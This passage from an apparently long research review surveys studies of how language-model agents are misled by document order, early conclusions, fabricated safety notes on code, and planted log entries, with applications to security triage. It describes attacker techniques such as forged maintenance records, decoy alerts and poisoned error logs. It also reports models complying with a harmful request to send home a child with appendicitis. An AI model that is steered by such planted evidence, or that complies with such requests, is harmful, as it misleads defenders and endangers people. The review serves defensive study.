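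The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often models gave the wrong name when the wrong document came first. In a second test, the models received all five relevant documents at once and had no search tool. The last column shows how often they declined to choose in the search test.

| Model | Searching | All documents supplied | Declined to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | 21% |
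| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

In the search test, the agents had only three tool calls, one of which was the search, so they could open at most two documents. An agent that opened one document supporting each name had no basis for choosing between them. GLM-5 usually declined to choose, which was sensible. Most of the others chose according to the order at least some of the time. When the models had all five documents, they could see that three supported one name and two the other, which probably explains much of the difference between the two tests.

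The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 5's problem was stopping too soon. In the wrong-first trials, it gave the wrong name in 43% of the 142 trials in which it didn't open the right document and in none of the 58 in which it did. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 of 200 trials and still gave the wrong name in 69% of them. Making an agent read more would probably help Claude Opus 5 but not GPT-5.6 Sol.

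An agent's earlier work can have a similar effect to a first document. Xiao and Yu gave agents either a record of ten searches that had led nowhere or an equally long record about irrelevant documents, then measured how often they moved to a more productive line of search. Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of cases after the irrelevant record but in only 23.5% after the failed searches. Seven other models switched less often after the failed searches, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected. An intruder who leads an agent down a false trail may therefore gain more than the time the agent spends on it, because the agent may then be less likely to switch to a better one.

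*WebAnchor* (2026) measured how a bad first step affects web research. The researchers chose questions that an open research agent sometimes answered correctly, gave it a correct or an incorrect first step, and let it continue eight times from there. With an incorrect first step, its success rate fell by 24% to 31% on three collections of questions. This drop combines the particular influence of the first step with the harm a mistake would do at any step.

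Models can also stick to their own first answer. *DERELAB* (2026) added information that changed the correct answer during a conversation. GPT-5.1 kept its original answer in 43% of such cases on one type of reasoning and 5% on another. The smaller GPT-5-mini did so in 2% on both, so the more capable model revised its answer less often. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) found that in staged medical cases, about two thirds of first diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete remained so in the final round.

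### Alert titles and severity labels

A triage agent usually reads the alert first, which has a title such as "Possible data theft" or "Routine scan detected" and often a severity label from low to critical. The title suggests an explanation, and the label works like a numeric anchor. The agent may then read an overview of the most frequent log events, which anyone who can produce a lot of traffic can influence. An intruder who knows which activity triggers which alert may also be able to trigger a minor one before the serious one, so that the case first looks harmless to the agent.

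This application to security is an inference, because none of the experiments above used alerts or logs. Xiao and Yu's experiments come closest, since their agents had a limited number of steps to search for unfamiliar facts. In another of their tests, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, much as an alert title proposes an explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, mainly because its searches found documents that contradicted the suggestion less often. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable effect. But a model may defer more to a user than to an alert title.

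A direct test would give an agent the same case with different severity labels. Suppose its mean risk rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 4.1 when the alert is labeled severity 2 and 5.9 when it is labeled severity 8. The anchoring index, which is the change in rating divided by the change in label, is 1.8/6 = 0.3. Some of this effect is justified, because the rule that assigns the label reflects real experience. Researchers could estimate the justified part from past alerts with known outcomes and compare it with the index. They could also withhold the label until the agent has reported what it found in the logs, following the staged procedure that Dror and Kukucka proposed for examiners.

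To catch errors caused by the order of documents, a defender could run each case twice with the results in opposite orders and pass it to a person if the conclusion changes. Xiao and Yu did not test this remedy, but their figures suggest how often it could flag a case. The 45.5-point gap for GPT-5.6 Sol means that its answer changed in at least 45.5% of the pairs. The check would require twice as many runs and would miss a forgery that misled the agent in both orders. Shuffling the results once would stop an intruder from choosing which record comes first, but the error would still occur at random.

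## Early commitment: answering before the evidence is in

In Xiao and Yu's search experiment, when a wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong name only in trials where it stopped without opening the right document. Doctors call this mistake premature closure, and several studies from 2026 have measured it in language models that diagnose patients. Medical cases are useful for this because findings arrive one at a time, as they do in an investigation, and the researchers know the right diagnosis.

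### Exam questions without a right answer

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on American licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on African medical schools. They removed the correct option from half of each set, and the prompt allowed the models to abstain. They also used 861 realistic health conversations and 191 adversarial questions that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. They then repeated every test with a "safety prompt" that told the models to abstain or express uncertainty when they lacked a sound basis for an answer.

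| Test | Premature closure means | Ordinary prompt, average (range) | Safety prompt, average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, correct option removed | Choosing any option | 70% (55–81%) | 48% (29–65%) |
| AfriMed-QA, correct option removed | Choosing any option | 70% (53–82%) | 48% (34–66%) |
| Health conversations | Answering directly when the model should have asked, hedged or urged immediate care | 30% (21–45%) | 23% (16–38%) |
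| Adversarial questions | Answering confidently instead of asking, hedging, refusing or urging care | 78% (59–91%) | 65% (51–82%) |

The safety prompt reduced accuracy on the intact exam questions by only about one percentage point for four of the models. Grok 3 improved most on the altered questions, but it also got fewer of the intact ones right. On the adversarial questions, every model still answered prematurely more than half the time.

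The 30% figure understates the problem, because 250 of the 861 conversations contained enough information for a direct answer. Without them, the models answered too soon in about 42% of conversations. They did so in 73% to 96% of cases when a question was vague but showed no sign of danger, and in 5% to 36% when a vague question suggested an emergency. The models were therefore much more cautious about signs of danger than about missing information. A forged maintenance record removes the signs of danger from a case, which may be enough to make a model stop asking questions.

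GPT-5.4 graded the answers, with Claude Opus 4.7 as a second judge. Both were also among the models tested, and their grades agreed fairly well. The adversarial questions measure compliance with bad requests as well as closure. One described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis.

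The exam format has a similar weakness. A multiple-choice question implies that one of the options is right, and exams usually don't penalize guessing, so some of the 70% probably reflects test-taking habits. An investigator has no list of possible explanations to choose from and can usually ask for another record.

### Models that had to request the tests

Braitsch and colleagues tested whether models ask for the information they need. They wrote 20 difficult cases, nearly all of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds: a first visit, a hospital stay, and a final stage when genetic results became available. At each turn, a model could request one piece of information or commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan. The figures below are averages over 32 models.

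| | First visit | Ward | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per case | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of the available information obtained | 57% | 57% | 26% |
| Diagnosis fully correct | 49% | 45% | 42% |
| Diagnosis wrong | 17% | 7% | 12% |

In the final stage, the models often didn't read the genetic results or the patient's response to earlier treatment, although the choice of treatment depended on them. Models that obtained more of the available information scored higher overall (correlation 0.69). This doesn't prove that more requests would have helped the weaker models, because a better model may both request more and understand more. The benchmark also cut off models that made too many wrong requests. About 17% of requests were invalid, and another 15% were for results that weren't available yet.

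Of the 323 faulty first diagnoses, 212 were still marked incorrect at the final stage, usually because the model's answer was incomplete rather than because it had kept the wrong disease. The researchers counted partly correct diagnoses as incorrect, and the required answer became more specific with each round. In one case, models correctly moved from a bone marrow disorder to acute myeloid leukaemia when the evidence changed, but they didn't name the full subtype and its genetic risk group. For the same reason, about half of the diagnoses that were right in the first round were marked incorrect in the last. Recovery varied widely between models, with Claude Opus 4.5 correcting all six of its faulty first diagnoses and Qwen3 Next 80B correcting one of 14.

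In a security case, the equivalent would be an agent that correctly reports a login from an administrator's account but never checks which machine it came from.

A well-argued report is also poor evidence that the agent gathered enough information. Another model graded 1,008 of the written reasoning records for quality, and 91% reached the level that medical educators have proposed for good clinical reasoning. But average accuracy across the 32 models was only 56%. The models often reasoned soundly from the information they had requested, but they had not requested enough.

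### Waiting for the deciding finding

Measuring whether a model answers too early requires knowing when it has enough evidence to answer. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) identified that point in 1,050 published medical cases. The model being tested receives about 26 findings per case, one at a time. After each finding, it either waits or chooses one of ten possible diagnoses, which ends the case. Three other models marked the first finding at which the evidence ruled out all nine wrong diagnoses, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. People checked just a sample of these marks, so some may be off by a finding or two, but the results held when the researchers allowed for that.

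Without extended reasoning, models answered too early in anywhere from 24.6% of cases (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) to 99.1% (Qwen3-8B). Feng and colleagues then reran the cases that a model had answered too early and blocked any answer until the deciding finding arrived. Accuracy on these cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model. The models therefore had much of the medical knowledge they needed and lost accuracy by answering too soon. The block is not a practical remedy, because an investigator doesn't know in advance which finding will settle the case.

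Some models have the opposite problem and often give no answer. Claude Opus 4.8 answered too early in 11.3% of cases but gave no answer in 59.8%, so a triage agent that behaved this way would send most of its alerts back to the analysts.

Waiting also only partly protects against false evidence. In 318 cases, the researchers inserted a finding that pointed to a wrong diagnosis, in a weak and a strong version. When they inserted it early, the strong version lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weak one. A misleading finding shifted the models towards the wrong diagnosis even when they already had sufficient evidence.

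In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), Fang, Chen and colleagues let models change their answers as more of a case arrived. They told the models to wait until they had enough information, but the models gave over 55% of their first answers within the first two turns. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 600 of the 1,035 cases.

| Model | First answer | Final answer, after all the evidence | Question withheld until the end | Whole case at once |
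|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4 | 88.8 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| Med42 70B (medical) | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Med42 8B (medical) | 38.7 | 48.9 | 62.5 | 72.5 |

GPT-5-mini recovered almost fully from an early wrong answer because it kept reading and corrected itself. The two medical models recovered only partly, and they did better when the question came last, which suggests that their first answer influenced how they read the rest. For a strong model, the main danger of an early verdict is therefore that it stops looking for evidence. This matters most where a verdict triggers an automated step, such as closing an alert.

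Some findings prompted an answer more than others. When laboratory results appeared in the second of ten turns, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer in that turn in 75% of cases, compared with 13.9% when they appeared in the fifth. A precise, technical-looking record may have the same effect on an agent reading logs, though these studies didn't test that.

### How an early error grows

A language model writes one token at a time, and everything it has already written becomes part of the input for the next token. An agent's input also includes what it wrote in earlier steps. If the agent notes after its second query that a login "was part of scheduled maintenance", that note sits next to the log entries in its input, and the agent may later treat it as another finding.

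The earlier example, in which intruders had learned to forge maintenance records, shows how large this effect can be. One record multiplied the odds of "benign" by 1.8 and left a 12.2% probability of intrusion. If the agent counts its own note as a second record of the same strength, the odds of "benign" rise to 13 to 1 and the probability of intrusion falls to 7.2%. If it repeats the conclusion in a summary and counts that too, the odds rise to 23 to 1 and the probability falls to 4.1%. This is below the 5% threshold for closing the case, although the agent has learned nothing since it found the record.

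Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false claim. When the researchers presented these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Similarly, the models in the medical experiment of Sakib and colleagues could reject the planted passages they had followed.

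Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the effect over whole conversations. They split 600 tasks into small pieces and revealed at most one per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and only the last piece mentions that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before then will say three hours, but the right answer is five. Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models got the whole task at once. The splitting itself lost little information, since models given all the pieces in a single message kept about 95% of their original scores. In the split conversations, the models often proposed full solutions too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those attempts. Restating all the facts at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, about halfway back to the 93.0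 it scored when given the whole task at once.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested directly whether the models' own replies caused the failures. They replayed finished conversations of this kind with the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. On tasks scored as right or wrong, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures, so the overall success rate rose from 69% to 75%. Some of the new successes may be due to chance, since the models' answers vary between runs even at the least random setting. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse without its earlier replies, as did the models in general on programming tasks, presumably because some of the replies contained useful work.

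Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone wrong. In 76 of 157 tasks scored as right or wrong, changing a single reply was enough for success in at least one attempt. The reply that mattered could come anywhere in the conversation, so deleting an agent's oldest or newest notes would not reliably remove the harmful one.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers a different explanation of the losses in conversation, which is that a model lacking information makes a reasonable guess about what a typical user wants instead of asking endless questions. Rewriting messages to clarify the user's intent recovered much of the lost performance. This explanation fits conversations where the user leaves out details better than investigations, where the question is usually clear but facts are missing.

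### Whether longer reasoning helps

Turning on thinking mode made all seven open models that Feng and colleagues tested answer earlier, even though longer reasoning could give a model time to notice that it doesn't know enough yet.

| Model | Answered too early, thinking off | Thinking on | Correct answers, thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6% | 99.7% | 30.5% | 12.0% |
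| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

Guessing among ten diagnoses would be right 10% of the time, so Qwen3-14B with thinking did barely better than chance. One possible reason is that training rewards reasoning models for ending their reasoning with an answer, which makes them less likely to choose "wait". Feng and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they didn't run the comparison on the large closed models.

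Laban and Hayashi found that when information arrived gradually, the performance of the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 fell about as much as that of ordinary models. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long dialogues, thinking modes helped only slightly when a model had to wait for certain conditions before acting. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, corrected most of its early errors in a test by Fang and colleagues. But that test compared different models rather than the same model with and without reasoning, so it is unclear whether reasoning caused the recovery.

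### A separate check before the verdict

Feng and colleagues got better results by separating the proposal of a diagnosis from the decision to submit it. In their system, a model proposes a diagnosis, and a second call with a fresh context reviews it against the competing diagnoses. The reviewer must quote the findings that support the proposal and list any missing information that could change it. A program checks that the quotations match the patient's record word for word. If the check fails or something important is missing, the system waits to submit the diagnosis. The system also uses a reference collection, compiled from other published cases, of findings that distinguish similar diseases.

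Accuracy rose by 12 to 51 points across the five models tested. When the case contained strong misleading evidence, the share of wrong diagnoses of the kind that evidence suggested fell from 27–66% to 6–16%. In a smaller test, removing the reference collection lowered accuracy more (by 9 to 14.5 points) than removing the reviewer did (by 3.5 to 9 points).

Two parts of this design would be weaker against an intruder. A forged log entry would pass the quotation check because its words are in the log. Waiting also helps this system because more genuine findings always arrive, but an agent investigating a break-in has to look for them. The agent's reviewer would therefore have to name the next source to query as well as the gap.

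### Measuring closure in an investigation

The medical measures can be adapted to an investigation by counting the evidence sources an agent had not read when it gave its verdict. Some sources matter more than others, so it also matters which ones the agent left unread. Suppose an intruder could alter three of a case's six sources (the workstation log, the maintenance log and the staff messages) but not the other three (the central login server, the ticketing system and the door records). One agent reads only the three sources the intruder could alter and closes the case as benign. Another reads the maintenance log, the login server and the ticketing system. Both leave three sources unread, but the first agent misses all three protected sources, while the second misses only the door records.

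The researchers who build a test case know which sources could change the verdict, so they can calculate:

closure score = deciding sources unread at the verdict / all deciding sources available

If the three protected sources are the deciding ones, the first agent scores 3/3 = 1 and the second 1/3. To find out whether planted evidence caused the early stop, the researchers would run the same case twice, once with the forged record and once with a genuine record for another machine. If the score is 0.2 with the genuine record and 0.7 with the forged one, the false explanation cut the search short. If it is 0.7 with either record, the agent stops early anyway.

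The score measures only what the agent opened. In Xiao and Yu's test, GPT-5.6 Sol usually opened the right document and still gave the wrong name, so researchers need to report accuracy alongside the score. The time before an agent first acts is easier to record but cruder, because a slow agent may have spent it on the wrong files. An agent could also score perfectly by reading everything, so researchers should count the queries it makes after it has seen enough to decide. In a security team with thousands of alerts, those extra queries delay the next case.

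## Fabricated safety notes given to code auditors

The diagnostic system of Feng and colleagues could not check whether the patient's record was true, but a model reviewing program code can check a claim directly. If a note says that line 12 rejects negative numbers, the model can read line 12. Several studies from 2026 gave models doubtful or false claims about code and asked them to look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit.

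A false assurance is a fabricated claim that something is safe, such as the forged maintenance record in the earlier examples. A false alarm is a fabricated claim that something is dangerous.

### Six sets of notes on the same code

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) used PrimeVul, a public collection of C and C++ functions (small units of a program) from open-source software. Each flawed function is paired with the version in which developers fixed the flaw. An auditor should flag the first and clear the second, so one that flags everything gets exactly half of them right.

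Liu and Gao wrote a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. For each risky operation, such as reading a list item by its position, the analyser writes a note listing which checks protect the operation and what remains unprotected. Liu and Gao then gave models the same functions with different notes.

| Condition | Notes attached to the function | Functions in the main set |
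|---|---|---|
| None | No notes | 374 |
| All true | Everything the analyser found | 374 |
| True and relevant | Only notes on operations that the fix affected | 189 |
| True but irrelevant | Only warnings about other operations | 183 |
| False assurance | On flawed functions, a claim that the missing check exists | 83 |
| False alarm | On fixed functions, a claim that an existing check is missing | 97 |

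The main comparisons are between a false note and a true one about the same operations in the same function, so the difference in verdicts doesn't come from merely having a note. Liu and Gao wrote the false notes so that a reader could disprove them from the function's code alone. One cited a line as an index check, but that line only returned an error code.

The study covered 916 pairs of functions, 11 model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits. Liu and Gao divided the pairs into a main set of 187, a held-out set of 192, a development set of 237 and a final test set of 300, a separation that mattered for the remedies.

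### What the notes did to the verdicts

True notes hardly helped. Showing the models everything the analyser had found raised accuracy by 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to +0.07). The models rarely misread the code, so the notes added little to what they could learn from it.

False notes had opposite effects depending on their direction. The table shows the first four configurations, and its first two rows are the same DeepSeek model with reasoning off and on.

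| Model | Flawed functions detected, true note → false assurance | Fixed functions cleared, true note → false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat (reasoning off) | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash (reasoning on) | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro (reasoning on, small subset) | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus (reasoning off) | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

When given false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten flawed functions that it had caught with true notes, and the reverse happened with only one function. In a later round with seven new models, four detected significantly fewer flaws. Detection fell by 19 points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and by 14 and 13 points for two Qwen3.7 models. Notes that raised false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations, and significantly raised it in two.

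The apparent protection from reasoning in the DeepSeek model (second row) comes mostly from the model flagging more functions overall. Without any notes, it flagged 36% of functions with reasoning off and 69% with it on. A model that flags most functions will still flag a flawed one after a false assurance. With reasoning on, it disputed the false assurances in only 14% of its answers, compared with 28% with reasoning off. Both reasoning configurations ran at a low effort setting, so these results don't show what long reasoning would do.

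To reduce the influence of a model's general suspicion, Liu and Gao measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = share of flawed functions judged safe with the false note − share judged safe with the true note

alarm shift = share of fixed functions judged vulnerable with the false note − share judged vulnerable with the true note

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

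The asymmetry is 0 if a model follows both kinds of false note equally. Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing the first four configurations, so they wrote down their prediction and planned analysis before running the seven new models. False assurances moved those models towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, while false alarms moved them 0.06 away from "vulnerable". The asymmetry averaged +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six of the seven. The exception, Kimi K2.6, flagged most functions regardless of the notes. Nobody outside the project time-stamped the prediction to confirm when it was written.

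For flawed functions, replacing the true note with the false one removed a warning about the missing check and added a claim that the check was there. Relevant true notes had raised deepseek-chat's detection of flawed functions by about 6 points over no notes, so perhaps half of its 11-point loss came from losing the warning rather than from the false claim. An intruder who overwrites a suspicious log entry with an innocent one would also get both effects.

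### Why models check alarms more than assurances

In its written answers, deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 78 of 97 cases (80%) and false assurances in 23 of 83 (28%). Six of the seven new models also disputed alarms more often. Alibaba's qwen-plus disputed assurances more often, and it was one of the models that false assurances didn't mislead on these functions. Liu and Gao counted disputes with a word-matching rule that misses some. Using two language models to classify a sample of the answers instead gave rejection rates of 70–81% for alarms and 43–50% for assurances.

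Liu and Gao's explanation is that an alarm gives the model something to look for. When a note warns of a missing check at a certain operation, the model goes there, finds the check and clears the function, sometimes more readily than if the note had been true. When the model is instead assured that the work is already done, it repeats this as fact and moves on to another part of the code. People make a similar mistake, known as automation bias, when they accept an automated aid's output without checking it.

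Another possible explanation is that assurances are harder to refute, since proving that a check is absent can take more work than finding one that exists. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat only to check each claim against the code.

| Claims | Refuted | Confirmed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assurances | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| False alarms | 79% | 6% | 15% |
| True assurances | 2% | 90% | 8% |
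| True warnings | 45% | 31% | 24% |

When asked, the model refuted the two kinds of false claim about equally often, so it probably often did not check the claims during the audits, though difficulty may also have played a part. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim in 48 of the fixed functions but in only 36 of the flawed ones.

The model also rejected almost half of the genuine warnings, as the last row of the table shows. Its scepticism made the false alarms harmless in this experiment, but an agent that triages security alerts with the same scepticism could dismiss real attacks.

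As one attempted remedy, Liu and Gao removed every statement that a check existed, including the fabricated ones, and left the rest of the notes in place. This didn't improve detection on the functions that had carried false assurances. If the false statements had caused all the harm, detection should have recovered. The model may have taken an operation listed without a warning as an assurance, or the missing warning may have mattered more than the false claim. Liu and Gao acknowledge that their study doesn't demonstrate the mechanism. They also suggest that models trained to agree with users may accept claims that shorten the task.

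The prompt also described the analysis as exact for the function's code, so the models were partly obeying the operator when they deferred to the analysis.

### Instructions and separate checks

Liu and Gao first tried changing how the notes appeared in the audit prompt. The most successful of four wordings presented each assurance as a claim that the model still had to verify. On the main set of 83 functions, it raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%, with 16 functions gained and one lost. This gain was probably partly luck, because they chose the wording based on its results on the same functions. On the held-out set, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, with ten functions gained and five lost, which could easily be chance.

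Asking the model to quote the relevant code before relying on a note helped less. Printing the cited line of code next to each note did not help, even though that line contradicted the false claim. The code helped only when something made the model compare it with the note.

They then developed new methods on the development set and chose one before opening the final test set. In the chosen method, a separate call receives the code and the notes and marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, quoting the lines that decide it. The auditing call then receives the confirmed and unclear claims, along with a list of the refuted ones.

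| Final test set, false assurances | Without the check | With the check | Functions gained / lost | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 54% | 66% | 23 / 6 | 0.002 |
| qwen-plus | 78% | 84% | 15 / 7 | 0.13 |

The accuracy of deepseek-chat with true notes didn't change. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and detection with true notes fell by 5 points, but neither change was statistically significant. The method clearly worked for one of the two models, and it roughly doubles the number of model calls.

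The separate check also raised deepseek-chat's detection on the test set by 12 points, although false assurances had lowered it by only 6 compared with true notes. This makes sense because when the check finds that a claimed safeguard doesn't exist, it has found the flaw itself. On the development set, withholding the refuted claims without mentioning them helped only half as much as listing them. A refuted record may be equally informative in an investigation, as in the earlier example of the edited workstation log.

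### Claims in the question and labels on the code

In the other studies, the claims were about the code in general instead of a particular line. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured a framing effect, a change in judgment caused by how a question is presented. Six models received 497 files, about half with a known vulnerability and half with that vulnerability fixed. The prompt was neutral, or it suggested or asserted that the code was either flawed or secure. The table compares the neutral prompt with the strongest assurance, which asserted that the specific type of flaw was absent.

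| Model | Flawed files flagged, neutral → told it is secure | Fixed files flagged, neutral → told it is secure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 68.4% → 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 95.2% → 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 92.8% → 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 95.7% → 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 88.0% → 71.2% |

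The two weakest models more or less repeated what the prompt said. Even with a neutral prompt, every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly flagged at least 88% of the fixed files. Every model except Claude Opus 4.5 gave the wrong reason for most of its correct flags on flawed files. When told that the code was secure, the two Claude 4.5 models dropped more flags on fixed files than on flawed ones, so they became better at telling the two apart. Naming the type of flaw may have helped by pointing them to it. Telling the models that a flaw was present changed little for most of them because they were already flagging nearly everything, so the small change doesn't show that they resist false alarms.

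In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) varied the information that accompanied code given to eight models. One version said an automated analysis had marked the code safe, and another said it had marked the code vulnerable. Others described the code's author as a senior expert or a beginner, or changed how the task was worded. On average, the task's wording had the largest effect, followed by the earlier verdict and then the description of the author.

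After an alarming cue, the models flagged more flawed functions but also more fixed ones, so they got no better at telling the two apart. Across 48 combinations of model and cue, each extra percentage point of detection came with 0.994 extra points of false alarms. Suppose a model flags 60 of 100 flawed functions and 50 of 100 fixed ones, so 55% of its flags are correct. If a cue adds 20 flags to each group, 53% are correct. In one condition, GPT-5.2 newly flagged nine flawed functions but correctly named the flaw in only two.

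Shahriar and colleagues argue that this rules out a sensible use of the cue, because closer inspection of sound code would not find flaws. The flaws the models invented support that argument. But a reader who trusted the earlier analysis would also flag more functions, sound or flawed, and the models could not know that the researchers had attached the same label to every function. The experiment is stronger evidence that models don't inspect code more closely after a warning than that they should have ignored the warning.

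The result also limits how far Liu and Gao's finding about false alarms applies. An earlier verdict of "vulnerable" made several models flag many more sound functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, flagged fixed functions at a rate 32 percentage points higher when the earlier verdict was "vulnerable" than when it was "safe". That kind of alarm doesn't include a location, so the model has nothing specific to refute. Alarms can also mislead when they come from another agent. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), a model auditing the work of a chain of Claude agents was free to report no defect. It named a culprit in 62.6% of sound cases where an agent had raised a false alarm, but in only 40.4% of the cases that had a defect.

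### A null result for planted comments

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found that false assurances had almost no effect when written as comments, the notes that programmers leave in their code and that the computer ignores. Thornton wrote 100 short programs with one flaw each and tested eight models on them, with and without comments making false claims, such as that the security team had already approved the code. The comments changed the share of missed flaws by between a 5-point fall and a 4-point rise, and none of the differences was statistically significant (all p > 0.21).

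Three models appear in both Thornton's study and that of Shahriar and colleagues, so the choice of models doesn't explain why the results differ. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, found 72% of Thornton's flaws without comments and 71% with them. On the C and C++ functions used by Shahriar and colleagues, its detection rate differed by 41 percentage points depending on whether the earlier verdict was "safe" or "vulnerable".

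Several differences in design could account for this. Thornton's programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, and he had confirmed that a static analyser could detect each flaw. Shahriar and colleagues found that cues had less influence on the detection of flaws with an obvious signature. An earlier verdict moved detection of these flaws by about 13 points on average, compared with 20 for flaws that require following a program's logic. Easily detected flaws can't be the whole explanation, because the open models in Thornton's test missed 28% to 47% of the flaws and still didn't get worse.

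The apparent source of the claim also differed. In the framing study, the assurance came in the operator's prompt. Shahriar and colleagues put their cues there too, and Liu and Gao used their prompt to vouch for the analyser. Thornton put the claims in the code itself, where whoever wrote the flaw could also have written the comment, and models have been trained on many comments that don't match the code. Blunt claims of safety can raise suspicion, as Alexopoulos and colleagues found when they added them to descriptions of proposed code changes.

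Thornton's scoring may have hidden some of the comments' effect. It counted a flaw as found if the answer contained any of a list of keywords. A planted comment that denies a flaw also names it, so a model that repeated the comment while declaring the code safe could be credited with finding the flaw. He found one such case among 14 answers to the more elaborate comments. He argues that scoring errors cancel out because the same keywords apply to the code with and without comments, but only the commented version contains a denial for the model to repeat. He also didn't measure false alarms and ran each test only once.

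Fixed comments are a weak test of what a determined attacker can do, because an attacker who can try comments on a copy of the reviewer and revise them is much more successful.

Thornton's best defence was to give the models a static analyser's warnings as items to verify. They then found 27 of the 57 flaws they had missed with false assurances planted in the comments. Every program in his test had a flaw, so the models could not go wrong by believing a warning. Removing all the comments was less successful. DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89%, probably because the comments had also contained useful information.

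### How far code resembles logs

Claims about code are unusually easy to verify here because the model's input includes the complete function, which nobody has altered to match the false note. The model can test a claim that line 12 contains a check by reading line 12.

Some claims in an investigation can be checked against other evidence. In Olympic Destroyer, for example, the file's startup code contradicted the forged Rich header. Similarly, a log entry that records a program starting at 03:10 contradicts another that shows it already running at 03:05. A separate call that checks each claim against the available records could catch such errors.

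But nothing in the server's logs can refute the forged maintenance record, so a careful checker would mark its claim as unclear. Only 14% of false assurances were marked unclear in the code experiment, but that could be the usual result in a log investigation. Suppose that an agent can settle one claim in five from its records, and that the checker does as well on those as deepseek-chat did on code. It would then refute 0.2 × 76%, or about 15%, of the forged claims instead of 76%. The agent would have to check the rest against a system the intruder couldn't reach.

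False alarms may also do more harm in logs than in code. When an alarm falsely reported a missing check, the model could find the check in the code and clear the function. But if a forged log entry shows an innocent employee's account copying files at 3 a.m., the agent may search for evidence of innocence and find none, because computers rarely record that a person didn't do something. The employee would then remain under suspicion.

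## False causes planted in system logs and seized disks

In the code experiments, the researchers gave the models the false notes together with the code. An investigating agent instead has to search for evidence, and may find a false record among thousands of genuine ones. Two demonstrations worked this way, one with the logs of running web applications and the other with a copy of a suspect's disk.

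### Outsiders who write in the error log

Companies use AI agents to diagnose failing computer systems and to propose or carry out repairs, a practice called AIOps (AI for IT operations). The agents read telemetry, which consists of logs, measurements such as memory use, and traces that follow a request from one component to the next. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could mislead these agents.

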